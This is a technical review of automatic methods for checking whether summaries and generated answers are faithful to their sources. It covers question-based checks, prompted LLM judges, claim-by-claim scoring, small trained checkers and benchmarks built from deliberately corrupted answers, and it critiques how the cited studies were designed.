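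Shorter questions copy less, but they can be ambiguous. One summary reports that heavy rain caused flash floods in Cambridgeshire early on Friday and that water got into at least 60 homes. The article mentions heavy rain in Cambridgeshire and bad weather in Norfolk and Lincolnshire. The phrase being checked is "Cambridgeshire", which is correct.

| Question | Answer from the article | Mark for "Cambridgeshire" |
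|---|---|---|
| Where was there heavy rain? | Norfolk and Lincolnshire | Wrong |
| Where has heavy rain caused flash flooding? | Cambridgeshire | Correct |
| Where has heavy rain caused flash flooding in the early hours of Friday? | none | Wrong |

The shortest question is clear to anyone who has read only the summary, which names a single place, but it becomes ambiguous when the model looks for the answer in the article. The longest question copies a time that the article does not give.

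To test whether people could write better questions than QAFactEval, the researchers wrote 2,186 questions for 150 CLIFF summaries and used them in place of the metric's usual ones. They wrote short, intermediate and long versions for each phrase. For a summary about government money for a new hospital in Somerset, the short question was "What does the plan propose to build?" The long version replaced "the plan" with "the plan that has been given a £3m boost by the government".

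None of the three question lengths located errors better than the automatic questions. The results improved significantly only when the researchers used the human labels to pick the best question for each phrase. They take this as evidence that most phrases have a question of the right length, but that no program can tell in advance which it is. The way they picked the questions weakens this evidence. The researchers chose the highest-scoring question for each correct phrase and the lowest-scoring one for each wrong phrase, which would raise the results even if the scores differed only by chance.

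### Whether stronger models would help

Kamoi and colleagues conclude that stronger models cannot fix the problem, and they recommend entailment models instead. Their reasoning holds for the design they tested. A perfect answering model would find no mention in the article of anything collected for 15 years, so the check would wrongly mark "matchbox labels" as an error. A model that overlooked the 15 years would answer "matchbox labels", and the phrase would be marked correct only by accident. This may be why copying made so little difference to QAFactEval on XSum.

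A better answering model can make a check better at detecting errors but worse at locating them. Suppose a summary says the judge postponed a case, but the source says the judge dismissed it. If the model correctly finds no answer in the source to "Who postponed the case?", the check detects the error but marks "the judge" as wrong instead of "postponed".

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it replaced only the question writer and kept an answering model that could only copy a phrase from the article or report that there was no answer. A large language model could reply that the author collected matchbox labels but that the article does not mention 15 years, which would correctly locate the error. A program could also compare questions of different lengths. If the article contains an answer to "What have I been collecting?" but not to "What have I been collecting for 15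 years?", the extra words are probably the error. The researchers scored each length separately and did not try this comparison.

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) prompts models to list a question's presuppositions, the claims it takes for granted, and then mark each one true or false. Weak checking made the models worse at answering questions in general.

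### One question per relation

Another remedy is to write questions that leave out the other details of the sentence, as Cattan and colleagues do in their method, QASemConsistency. Each question concerns one relation between an event and something connected with it, such as who did it or when, and "someone" and "something" stand in for everything else. For example, "Mary bought a book yesterday" gives three question-answer pairs: "Who bought something? Mary", "What did someone buy? A book" and "When did someone buy something? Yesterday".

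In QASemConsistency, an entailment model or a prompted language model receives each question with its answer and judges whether the source supports them. No model answers the questions from the source. The method is therefore a claim-by-claim check with claims written as question-answer pairs, which is close to what Kamoi and colleagues recommended.

In one example, a man with measles has died, but doctors have not established the cause of death. The summary mentions "a man who died of measles". Q² generates the question "Who died of measles?" for the phrase "a man", finds no matching answer and marks "a man" as wrong. QASemConsistency checks the two claims separately and finds that "Who died? A man" is supported but "How someone died? from measles" is not.

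The false detail can still appear in an answer. The same summary produces the pair "Who was examined? A man who died of measles", which the annotators marked as supported, so this time the copied error led to a missed mistake instead of a false alarm. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) object to question-answer pairs in general for this reason in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*. Their example is "When was someone investigated? Following Amazon's record number of sales", about an article in which the company was Philips and nothing suggested a record. A single mark for that pair does not separate the wrong company from the unsupported record.

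Smaller units did improve agreement between the annotators. Their kappa was 0.72 on the XSum summaries from CLIFF, twice the kappa for CLIFF's original word-by-word labels. For 27% of the events, the source supported some of the pairs but not others, so a single verdict on the whole event would have hidden where the error was.

Automatic judging was less accurate. GPT-4o, the best model tested, reached a balanced accuracy of 75.7% on pairs from CLIFF, 82.4% on those from biographies and 79.2% on those from AI search engine answers. Annotators had already removed some badly formed pairs, so a fully automatic version would probably do worse. Cattan and colleagues did not measure how well QAFactEval or QuestEval located the same errors, so the size of the improvement over them is unknown.

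QASemConsistency also has gaps. It treats "John's blue car" as one unit, so it cannot show that the car is right and the colour wrong. It also ignores the order of events. "John missed the train and arrived late" produces the same question-answer pairs as "John arrived late and missed the train", although the two sentences suggest opposite causes. *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages* (2026) describes similar questions that other researchers have designed for adjectives and for links between statements. Cattan and colleagues were still waiting for programs that could generate these questions reliably.

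*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which checks whether a generated image matches its prompt, handles false presuppositions by asking questions in order. For "a blue motorcycle", it first asks whether there is a motorcycle, and it asks about the colour only if the answer is yes. Without this rule, models sometimes answered that there was no motorcycle but that it was blue. The rule works only if an unasked question doesn't count as a failure. *FIHA* (2024) uses the same ordering but marks every dependent question wrong when the first one fails, which again turns one error into several.

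Both methods need each question to ask about a single detail. The yes-or-no questions in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* may ask about several. For example, if the answer to "Have I been collecting matchbox labels for 15 years?" is "no", it is unclear which detail is false.

Writing the questions from the source instead of the summary would prevent copying. *AskQE* (2025), which uses questions to find serious translation errors, reports that most of its questions were faithful to the source. For summaries, however, questions written from the source would miss many additions. For example, no question written from the collector's article would cover the added 15 years.

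Locating errors is hard even without questions. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues prompted models to describe each error in a summary, the best F1 was 0.67. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *SOPO* that GPT-5 reached an F1 of only 0.43 at marking the exact words, while a much smaller model that they trained for the task reached 0.63.

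## Prompted judges: one overall score or a verdict on each claim

A language model can also check a text against its source without writing questions. In the simplest design, the model receives both in a prompt and returns one score or label. In a longer procedure, the model splits the text into short claims and judges each one, and the score is the share of claims that the source supports. The best-known versions of both designs date from 2023, and researchers still use them.

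### One score for the whole text

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to grade summaries and chatbot replies. The prompt describes the task and a criterion, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. The model writes a list of evaluation steps, such as finding the article's main points and looking for them in the summary. It then receives those steps with the article and the summary, and fills in a score.

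Models often give most texts the same digit, and they usually give whole numbers even when the prompt requests decimals. G-Eval therefore averages the possible scores sᵢ, weighting each by the probability that the model assigns to it:

score = Σ p(sᵢ) · sᵢ.

Suppose the model gives one summary a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives another a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5. The most likely score for both is 4, but the weighted scores are 4.4 and 4.1. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers sampled 20 scores for each text and used their frequencies instead.

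The weighting added little accuracy. GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.507 with SummEval's expert ratings of faithfulness with the weighting and 0.501 without it. Leaving out the evaluation steps gave 0.493. The choice of model mattered much more, since GPT-3.5 reached only 0.386.

GPT-4 also did well on the summaries from the QAGS test. Its correlation was 0.558 on XSum, compared with 0.175 for QAGS itself, and 0.631 on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 0.545. An older evaluator called BARTScore, which measures how probable a summary is given the article, did better than GPT-4 on CNN/Daily Mail, at 0.735.

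The G-Eval prompt for faithfulness refers to "untruthful or misleading facts that are not supported by the source text". This wording mixes truth with support, so it is unclear how a judge should treat a true detail that is not in the source text.

Liu and colleagues also noticed a possible bias in judgments of general quality. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores than summaries by freelance writers, even among pairs where human judges preferred the writer's summary. The evidence is weak because the human judges hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07).

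Single overall scores are still common. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, collected them from ten models, on a scale of 1 to 5 for summaries and 1 to 3 for answers based on retrieved documents. For each text, their program predicts which judges will agree with human experts and averages those judges' scores. A three-point scale leaves little room to mark down a small error, though averaging several judges' scores allows values in between.

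### A verdict on each claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split biographies written by language models into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. If A is the list of claims in a text and C is the source, the score is

f = (number of claims in A that C supports) / (number of claims in A).

A model's FActScore is the average of f over its biographies, excluding prompts it declined to answer. The claims were checked against Wikipedia, which the models had not necessarily consulted, so the score measures agreement with Wikipedia rather than faithfulness to supplied material. The same calculation measures faithfulness when the claims are checked against a supplied document.

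The researchers evaluated individual claims because a single sentence often mixes right and wrong details. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences included both supported and unsupported claims.

In the automatic version, one model splits the text into claims and another judges each claim true or false, usually after reading relevant Wikipedia passages. The researchers also tried turning each claim into a question and comparing answers, but this worked less well because they could not control which questions the model wrote. The table compares three automatic checkers with human labels on biographies of 183 people. The LLaMA checker accepts a claim only if the claim also passes a second test, based on how probable its words are.

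| Checker | InstructGPT's score | ChatGPT's score | PerplexityAI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT without passages | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| LLaMA 7B with passages and the second test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

Without the passages, ChatGPT as a judge nearly doubled InstructGPT's score, so its prior knowledge was a poor substitute for the source. Min and colleagues report that their automatic score has an error of less than two percentage points, but only with the best checker chosen for each model being scored. The LLaMA checker's score for PerplexityAI is off by 9.9 points.

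A small error in the average can also hide many wrong verdicts. LLaMA made more mistakes than ChatGPT on individual claims, but they largely cancelled out in the average. Most of ChatGPT's mistakes were in the same direction, because it accepted claims that Wikipedia did not support.

The score also doesn't reflect how many claims a text contains. Two small models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both scored about 40%, but Alpaca's biographies averaged 17 claims and Vicuna's 46. A typical Vicuna biography therefore had about 27 unsupported claims, compared with about 10 for Alpaca.

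Es, James and colleagues designed RAGAS (*Ragas*, 2023) for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. It applies the same calculation to the retrieved text. The model first receives a prompt with the question and answer, and writes one or more statements from each sentence of the answer. It then receives a second prompt with all the statements and the retrieved text, and gives a brief explanation and a yes or no on whether the text supports each statement.

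To test RAGAS, the researchers took 50 Wikipedia pages about events since 2022 and had ChatGPT answer a question about each page twice, once with the page's introduction and once without. Human annotators chose the more faithful answer. RAGAS matched their choice 95% of the time. Asking ChatGPT to score each answer from 0 to 10 matched it 72% of the time, and asking ChatGPT to pick the better answer matched it 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

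This test was easy because the events were more recent than ChatGPT's training data, so the answers written without the page probably contained large errors rather than small ones. The comparison also favoured RAGAS because the researchers broke ties at random when both answers got the same score from 0 to 10. A judge that never ranked a pair wrongly but tied on 56% of pairs would average 72%. Other researchers have since compared RAGAS with judges on a harder test, using answers corrupted to varying degrees.

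Both claim-by-claim checks have newer implementations. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore, and *ragR* (2026) brings the RAGAS measures to the programming language R.

### One wrong date, scored both ways

An invented source reads, "The Harwick Museum reopened in May 2019 after a fire. Repairs took three years and cost £12 million, half of it from the council. Entry is free." A summary of it makes five claims but gives the wrong reopening year.

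| Claim in the summary | Supported by the source |
|---|---|
| The museum reopened in May 2018. | No |
| Repairs took three years. | Yes |
| Repairs cost £12 million. | Yes |
| The council paid half. | Yes |
| Entry is free. | Yes |

If every verdict is right, FActScore and RAGAS both give 4/5 = 0.8. A claim-by-claim check that overlooks the date gives 1.

G-Eval's score depends on whether the judge detects the wrong year and how heavily it penalizes the error. A judge that detects it might give probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to the scores 2, 3 and 4, for a weighted score of 3.3. A judge that misses it might give probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 to the scores 4 and 5, for a weighted score of 4.8. Another judge might detect the error and still give a 4 because the rest is accurate. The claim-by-claim score is easier to interpret and identifies the faulty claim.

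One error counts for less in a longer text, though, as it does with an average over questions. A 40-claim report with the same wrong year scores 39/40 = 0.975. Failing any text with an unsupported claim avoids this but causes more false alarms. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will fail 23% of faithful five-claim summaries and 87% of faithful 40-claim reports.

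Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, use a strict rule of this kind. A language model extracts the claims, and a small entailment model compares each one with up to 31 overlapping pieces of the source, from the whole document down to sixteenths of it. The score for a claim is

highest probability of support − highest probability of contradiction,

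where the two probabilities may come from different pieces. If any claim scores zero or less, the whole text fails. Otherwise the program takes the geometric mean of the claim scores, which one low score pulls down sharply. With four claims at 0.9 and one unsupported addition at 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.72 but the geometric mean is 0.37.

Their method beat others that used equally small models on three of four datasets. But taking the highest probability of contradiction from so many pieces might cause false alarms, for instance if one passage gives the date when a different museum reopened.

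### What splitting loses

A claim may not make sense on its own. "He resigned in March" doesn't identify who resigned, and "the award is for young novelists" doesn't identify the award. In FActScore, some claims elaborated on an earlier claim that turned out to be false. Annotators labelled these irrelevant, along with claims that had nothing to do with the person, and both kinds count as unsupported in the score. One invented award can therefore lower the score several times, once for each claim that elaborates on it.

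The splitter can replace "he" with a name, but a model that rewrites claims may also change what they say. It might correct "May 2018" to "May 2019" before anyone checks the claim. To prevent this, Oukelmoun and colleagues tell their model to copy claims word for word, but that leaves the pronouns in place.

Splitting a sentence into claims can also hide a false causal link. Suppose the source says that the museum closed after a fire and that visitor numbers had been falling. The summary says, "The museum closed because visitor numbers had fallen." A splitter may produce "The museum closed" and "Visitor numbers had fallen". The source supports both, so the sentence scores 1, although its main point is wrong. The splitter could keep the "because" as a third claim, but neither the definition of an atomic fact nor the RAGAS prompt requires it.

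Even a wrong date can disappear this way. In an example from Peisakhovsky and colleagues, a summary says that on July 16, 1969, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin took part in the Apollo 11 mission and landed on the Moon. In the source, July 16 is the launch date and the landing is four days later. If the splitter attaches the date only to the mission, the claim "Armstrong and Aldrin landed on the Moon" has no date to contradict the source, so it passes and the check misses the error.

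Verdicts on single claims cannot reveal a gap in how those claims fit together. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that calls her queen from 1553 and later says that she was excluded from the line of succession. Its claims are well supported, but it never explains how she regained her place. A judge that reads the whole text could notice this, although a strict definition of faithfulness would not count it as an error.

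Splitting a summary into claims can also count one mistake several times. If a summary of the article about Philips names Amazon instead, every claim about Amazon is wrong, so one wrong name can lower the score much more than one wrong date.

### Whole-text prompting and a claim pipeline compared

Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested how well both designs locate errors. They took 1,405 summaries, about 80% of them unfaithful, and wrote a short description of each error. The summaries came from an older dataset whose labels missed many errors, so the researchers had a language model suggest candidates and checked each one themselves. This raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131 and revealed errors in 128 of 500 summaries that the dataset had marked as faithful.

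Four models from 2024 then described the errors they found. In whole-text prompting, a model read the article and summary and listed every error it found. In the claim pipeline, which the researchers adapted from FActScore, the same model split the summary into claims, judged each one, described any errors and merged duplicates. GPT-4o matched the descriptions to the human list of errors, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92 measured against human matching.

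The table gives F1 scores for the errors that each model reported.

| Method | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 405B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text, instructions only | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Whole text, with worked examples | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Whole text, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Claim pipeline | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
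| Yes-or-no verdict first, then a list of errors | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The researchers conclude that letting a model reason freely works better than fixing the steps in advance. The evidence is weak, because most of the average gap comes from Gemini, which found 30% of the errors with the pipeline and 54% with free reasoning. For the other three models, the averages are 0.61 and 0.59. Prompting for reasoning made a bigger difference than whether the model judged the whole text or each claim, and without it, whole-text prompting did worse than the pipeline.

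The yes-or-no step made the judgments worse because the models passed too many unfaithful summaries. They caught more of them when the prompt asked for a list of errors and the researchers counted any non-empty list as a "no". A user who needs only a verdict may therefore do better to ask for the list.

The most common errors that the models missed were additions that were true. In one example, the source mentions a Japanese spacecraft that landed on an asteroid, and the summary adds the asteroid's correct name, Ryugu. When annotators replaced such details with false ones of the same kind, the model detected 88.1% of them. The model had missed all of the original errors before, so it might have caught some of them unchanged on a second attempt, but probably far fewer. Prior knowledge is therefore the likely reason for most of these misses.

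The models also raised false alarms. They often failed to recognize that a statement followed from the article, or they flagged details that the summary had left out, although the prompt told them to check only the statements in the summary. Because 80% of the summaries were unfaithful, the test contained few chances for false alarms. False alarms would make up a larger share of a judge's reports on mostly accurate text.

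### Small trained checkers

Claim-by-claim checking with a large model is expensive. A FActScore biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 claims, and checking each one against five passages takes 130 to 205 judgments. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small model, with 770 million parameters, that was trained only for this task and matched GPT-4's accuracy at a four-hundredth of the cost.

MiniCheck takes a document and a sentence and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for whether the document supports the sentence. If there are several documents, only one needs to support the sentence. The model checks whole sentences and doesn't need to split them into claims first to reach its accuracy.

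The checker's training data is designed to make it check every detail and combine evidence. In one procedure, a language model splits a claim into facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together. For "the museum reopened in 2019", these might be "The museum closed in 2016" and "It reopened three years later". GPT-4 then writes one document that contains all the sentences and another that leaves one out. The first document supports the claim and the second usually doesn't. GPT-4 checks this. A second procedure removes sentences from documents written by people. The two procedures produced about 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. Because GPT-4 wrote or labelled much of this material, its biases may carry over to the checker.

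One of the paper's examples shows why every detail needs checking. A summary says that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the interview, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labour. The sentence is half right, but a checker that looks for a rough match would pass it.

The same project created LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten datasets of human-labelled claims and documents. It covers news and dialogue summaries, answers from search engines, and Wikipedia sentences with their citations. Almost all the claims come from language models, with no errors inserted on purpose. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* later added another dataset and listed a larger version, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, as the best model, ahead of general models from 2024 such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.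 Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* reports that the model scores 77.4% and responds in about 200 milliseconds on a single graphics processor.

General models have since outperformed the original MiniCheck on several datasets. The table gives results collected by the website Wizwand in *Fact-checking on AggreFact CNN*, *Fact-checking on AggreFact Xsum* and *Binary Fact-checking on MediaSum*. The first two rows show balanced accuracy and the third shows F1 averaged over the two labels, so figures are comparable only within a row.

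| Summaries and date | MiniCheck | Claude | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail, February 2025 | 63.7 | 68.8 (3.5 Sonnet) | 66.8 (GPT-4o) |
| XSum, February 2025 | 70.8 | 75.7 (3.5 Sonnet) | 76.4 (GPT-4o) |
| MediaSum interviews, January 2026 | 74.3 | 85.4 (3.7 Sonnet) | 80.2 (GPT-5) |

Newer trained checkers have kept up better. On MediaSum, InFi-Checker-Qwen scored 80.4 and FactCG 79.1, about the same as GPT-5. GPT-5 scored lower than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a newer general model is not always a better judge on a given dataset.

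These comparisons include no general models newer than 2025. In August 2026, Oukelmoun and colleagues still listed a controlled comparison with MiniCheck as their next priority. The closest evidence from 2026 concerns factuality. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) had models answer questions about the author's own life, then tested other models as judges of the answers. The best judges reached an F1 of 0.93 at identifying known errors. One person's biography is a narrow test, and it doesn't show how the same judges would compare with a trained checker on long documents. The main arguments for small checkers are now cost and speed.

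### When a judge compares several texts

G-Eval and FActScore assess one text at a time, which rules out position bias. Pairwise comparisons and rankings of longer lists need a remedy for it.

The simplest remedy is an instruction to the judge. The judging prompt in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), which concerns general quality, tells GPT-4 not to let the order affect its judgment. Only a test with the order changed can show whether the instruction worked.

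Another remedy is to shuffle the order for each comparison, as *Unified Preference Optimization* (2024) does when GPT-4 Turbo judges helpfulness and safety. Suppose a judge picks the first text regardless of content in 20% of pairs and is right in the rest. Shuffling prevents either system from gaining an unfair advantage on average, but the judge still picks the wrong text in about 10% of pairs, and nobody can tell which ones.

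Having the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order, exposes cases where its choice depends on position. If it picks whichever text comes first both times, the verdicts conflict, and the user can record a tie or send the pair to a person. This doubles the number of comparisons. For longer lists, checking every order soon becomes impractical, since even four texts have 24 possible orders.

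Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, used seven of the 24. Their judge received a question and four answers and had to find the most factually reliable one. It had no source to consult, so the test concerns factuality and relies on the judge's prior knowledge. In each order, the judge scored every answer from 0 to 100 and noted major errors, invented details and appropriate expressions of uncertainty. The program combined the results for each answer as

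C = 0.50 · s + 0.25 · B + 0.20 · v + 0.05 · u,

where s is the average score, B reflects the answer's average rank, v is how often it came first, and u is how often the judge marked its uncertainty as appropriate. All four run from 0 to 100. The exact weights mattered little, and using ranks alone worked about as well.

On 300 questions, GPT-5.4 chose the right answer 86.0% of the time with one order and 91.3% with the combined score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 86.3% to 89.7%. These results average three runs of seven orders, or 21 model calls per question. A fairer comparison uses seven calls throughout.

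| Judge | One call | Seven calls, same order | Seven calls, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 86.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% |

Repeating the same order hardly helped, so GPT-5.4's gain seems to come from changing the order. For Claude, the last two columns differ by only four questions out of 300, which could be chance. GPT-5.4 reached the same 89.3% with three orders, so a user can get most of the benefit at less than half the cost.

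Order explains only some of the mistakes. If a judge were right 86% of the time in each order and its errors were independent across orders, a majority vote over seven orders would be right about 99% of the time. The actual votes were far less accurate because the judges made many of the same mistakes in every order. Changing the order cannot correct false information a model has learned or fix a consistent failure to detect a wrong date.

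The researchers also adapted the method to pairs of answers to difficult questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The program compares the answers in both orders, but changes the original verdict only if the model confirms the change in a separate pass, where it first works out the answer itself. On 100 pairs, accuracy rose by about three percentage points for each judge. Some of that gain may come from the extra pass, which gave the model another chance to solve the problem.

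## A test with answers corrupted step by step

The original test of RAGAS mostly involved large errors, so it showed little about how well the method detects small ones. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) compared RAGAS with single-score judges on answers that get worse in steps in *Can We Trust the Judges?*. RAGAS's claim-by-claim checks followed the corruption more closely than the judges did, but parts of the test's design favoured RAGAS.

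### Five versions of each answer

The researchers took 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers drawn mostly from Wikipedia. They chose answers of 250 to 700 characters. A language model paraphrased each answer, and this correct paraphrase is level 0.

A parser then marked the phrases that carry facts, such as dates, numbers and descriptions. It skipped the subject of each sentence and any phrase that shared a word with the question, because changing those could make the answer absurd. A language model ranked the remaining phrases by importance, and the program dropped the lowest-ranked ones. It divided the rest into four groups, each with a mix of important and minor phrases. At each level, the model replaced one more group with plausible but wrong details, so level 4 contains all the errors. This produced 500 answers.

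The table shows how one answer changes over the first levels. The question is "Who did the United States win its independence from?", and the answer describes Independence Day.

| Detail | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of day | federal holiday | federal holiday | federal holiday | unofficial event |
| What it celebrates | adoption of the Declaration | adoption of the Declaration | adoption of the Declaration | a proposal of the Declaration |
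| Date | July 4, 1776 | August 5, 1776 | August 5, 1781 | August 5, 1781 |
| Vote in Congress | two days earlier, on July 2 | two days earlier, on July 2 | several days earlier, on July 2 | several days earlier, on August 2 |

The answer to the question stays correct until level 4, where "British rule" becomes "Spanish rule". Level 1 also contradicts itself, since July 2 is not two days before August 5. A careful reader could find that error without the reference answer.

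### The correlations

Each judge received the question, the answer and the reference answer, then wrote feedback and gave a whole number from 1 to 5. The researchers used RAGAS's measure of factual correctness, which splits both the answer and the reference into claims and so also penalises omissions. They also tried a version that needs less computation, in which the language model is used only to split the texts and a small entailment model compares the claims.

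Scores should fall as the level rises, so a perfect method would have a correlation of −1.

| Method | Model | Rank correlation (Kendall's tau) | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.70 | −0.62 |
| Single score | Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.72 | −0.63 |
| Single score | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.76 | −0.71 |
| Single score | Gemma 3 4B | −0.79 | −0.63 |
| Single score | Phi-4 14B | −0.81 | −0.74 |
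| Single score | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.86 | −0.74 |
| RAGAS | GPT-4o mini | −0.95 | −0.87 |
| Claims and entailment model | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.94 | −0.83 |
| Claims and entailment model | Gemma 3 12B | −0.96 | −0.82 |

Prometheus 2 did worst, although its developers had trained it specifically to grade answers against a rubric. It often marked correct answers down and failed to penalise wrong ones enough.

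The most informative comparison is between the two rows for Llama 3.3 70B, which reached −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 inside the pipeline. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. In the pipeline, however, Llama only splits the text, and the entailment model gives the verdicts. The result therefore favours the whole pipeline over a single score from Llama, but it does not show that Llama would judge better if it checked one claim at a time.

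### How much of the gap comes from the test

Some of the gap may come from the scoring scale. The rank correlations appear to be calculated from the five answers to each question, then averaged over questions. If a judge scores the five versions 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3, it never ranks a worse answer above a better one, but three of the ten pairs are tied. The usual version of Kendall's tau is then −0.84, close to Llama's result as a judge. A claim-by-claim check gives fractions, so it can separate versions that get the same score on a five-point scale.

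Ties also make RAGAS's −0.95 weak evidence about small errors. A method that missed every first-level error, always giving levels 0 and 1 the same score, would also get −0.95 if it ranked the other levels perfectly.

The levels favour methods that count facts. Each level changes a further batch of facts, so a method that counts wrong facts will follow the levels almost by construction. RAGAS's average score fell from 1 to about 0.2, which the researchers point out matches the share of facts that their program left unchanged. The judges instead used a rubric that allows a 4 for minor flaws "that do not affect the overall understanding", and a wrong date in an answer about who ruled the American colonies could reasonably count as one.

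Two other examples show that an answer's level can have little to do with how serious its errors are. For "Who breaks a tie in the US Senate?", even the level 4 answer correctly names the vice president, and its errors concern matters such as which part of the Constitution contains the rule. One of the level 1 changes, from "a total of 264 times" to "approximately 264 times", doesn't even make the sentence false. For a question about who wrote the words of "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair", the level 1 answer already credits the song to Henry Bishop instead of Stephen Foster, then calls Foster the composer in the next sentence. A judge that scored the level 4 Senate answer above the level 1 song answer would lower its correlation but arguably be right. Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of problem and do not know how common they are.

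The choice of models also limits the result. The judges were open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, while RAGAS ran on GPT-4o mini, which the researchers did not test as a judge.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, ran a closer comparison with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Each model received the same question, reference and answer, and judged the answer either by splitting it into claims or by applying a rubric to the whole. When the wrong answers were common misconceptions that contradicted the reference, splitting was right 96% to 98% of the time and the rubric 93% to 97%. When the faulty answers were merely incomplete, accuracy fell to 55% to 78% with splitting and 70% to 85% with the rubric. A list of the claims in an answer doesn't show what the answer leaves out. Splitting the reference instead, and looking for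 each of its claims in the answer, raised accuracy to between 87% and 98% for the three models tested this way.

The misconceptions test faithfulness better than the incomplete answers, which can still be faithful. Splitting gained at most about three percentage points on the misconceptions. These were entirely wrong answers, which are easier to recognise than answers with one altered detail.

### A reference answer is not a source

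The EURECOM study measured agreement with a short reference answer, which contained the correct version of nearly every altered detail, often in similar words. A judge of faithfulness may instead have to find one sentence in a long document, and must accept any statement the document supports, even if a reference answer omits it.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much each kind of material helps a judge. On news summaries, a judge that saw only a correct reference summary had a balanced accuracy of 0.552, no better than the 0.565 it reached with nothing to compare against. A reference did help on questions with a single answer. On LLM-AggreFact, providing the source document raised three judges' scores from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795, and the cheapest judge with the source did better than the most expensive one without it.

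Tests on medical records support the same conclusion. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), judges that saw only an AI agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs, and they could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. They were much better at detecting misreported values when they had access to the patient data. The EURECOM correlations are therefore a better guide to marking short answers against a key than to checking summaries against an article.

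### Do people agree with the levels?

The researchers checked whether their program corrupts answers as well as a person does. For each of 20 questions, a human expert wrote five versions of the answer. Two evaluators then compared the expert's and the program's version at each level, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that fit the intended level better. They could also accept or reject both.

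On the 80 pairs above level 0, the two evaluators gave the same verdict 41 times, and on 32 of those they accepted both versions. Chance would have produced about 36 agreements, so kappa was only 0.113. The evaluators preferred opposite versions on only two pairs. The researchers conclude that the program's versions were no worse than the expert's, within a margin set beforehand.

Kappa is low partly because both versions so often seemed acceptable. The larger problem is that the evaluators knew the intended level of every answer, so the check doesn't show whether people would put the five versions in the same order or see the steps between them as equal. Asking people to rank the shuffled versions would have tested the order directly.

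### Earlier tests with planted errors

Researchers have tested evaluators by planting errors since at least 2020. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) inserted one, two or three errors into human-written summaries of news articles and conversations. They required a good evaluator's score to fall with each added error, whatever the type of error or text, and to match human judgments.

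Two versions of ROUGE often failed the first requirement. On XSum, when the errors did not involve names, the score from the version that counts single words rose from 10.61 for the original summaries to 10.92 for those with three errors. Scores from the versions that count sequences of two or three words generally fell, as they should. FEQA, the question-based check, fell from 27.9 to 15.8 when the errors involved names, but only to 26.1 when they did not. The smaller drop fits the weakness of such checks on wrong verbs.

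FEQA's performance on planted errors did not predict its performance on real ones. Its scores had a correlation close to −1 with the number of planted errors on all three kinds of text, partly because the researchers correlated only three averages. On real errors in 250 XSum summaries generated by a language model, the correlation between its scores and the amount of error was only 0.04. The EURECOM study did not check its results against naturally occurring errors.

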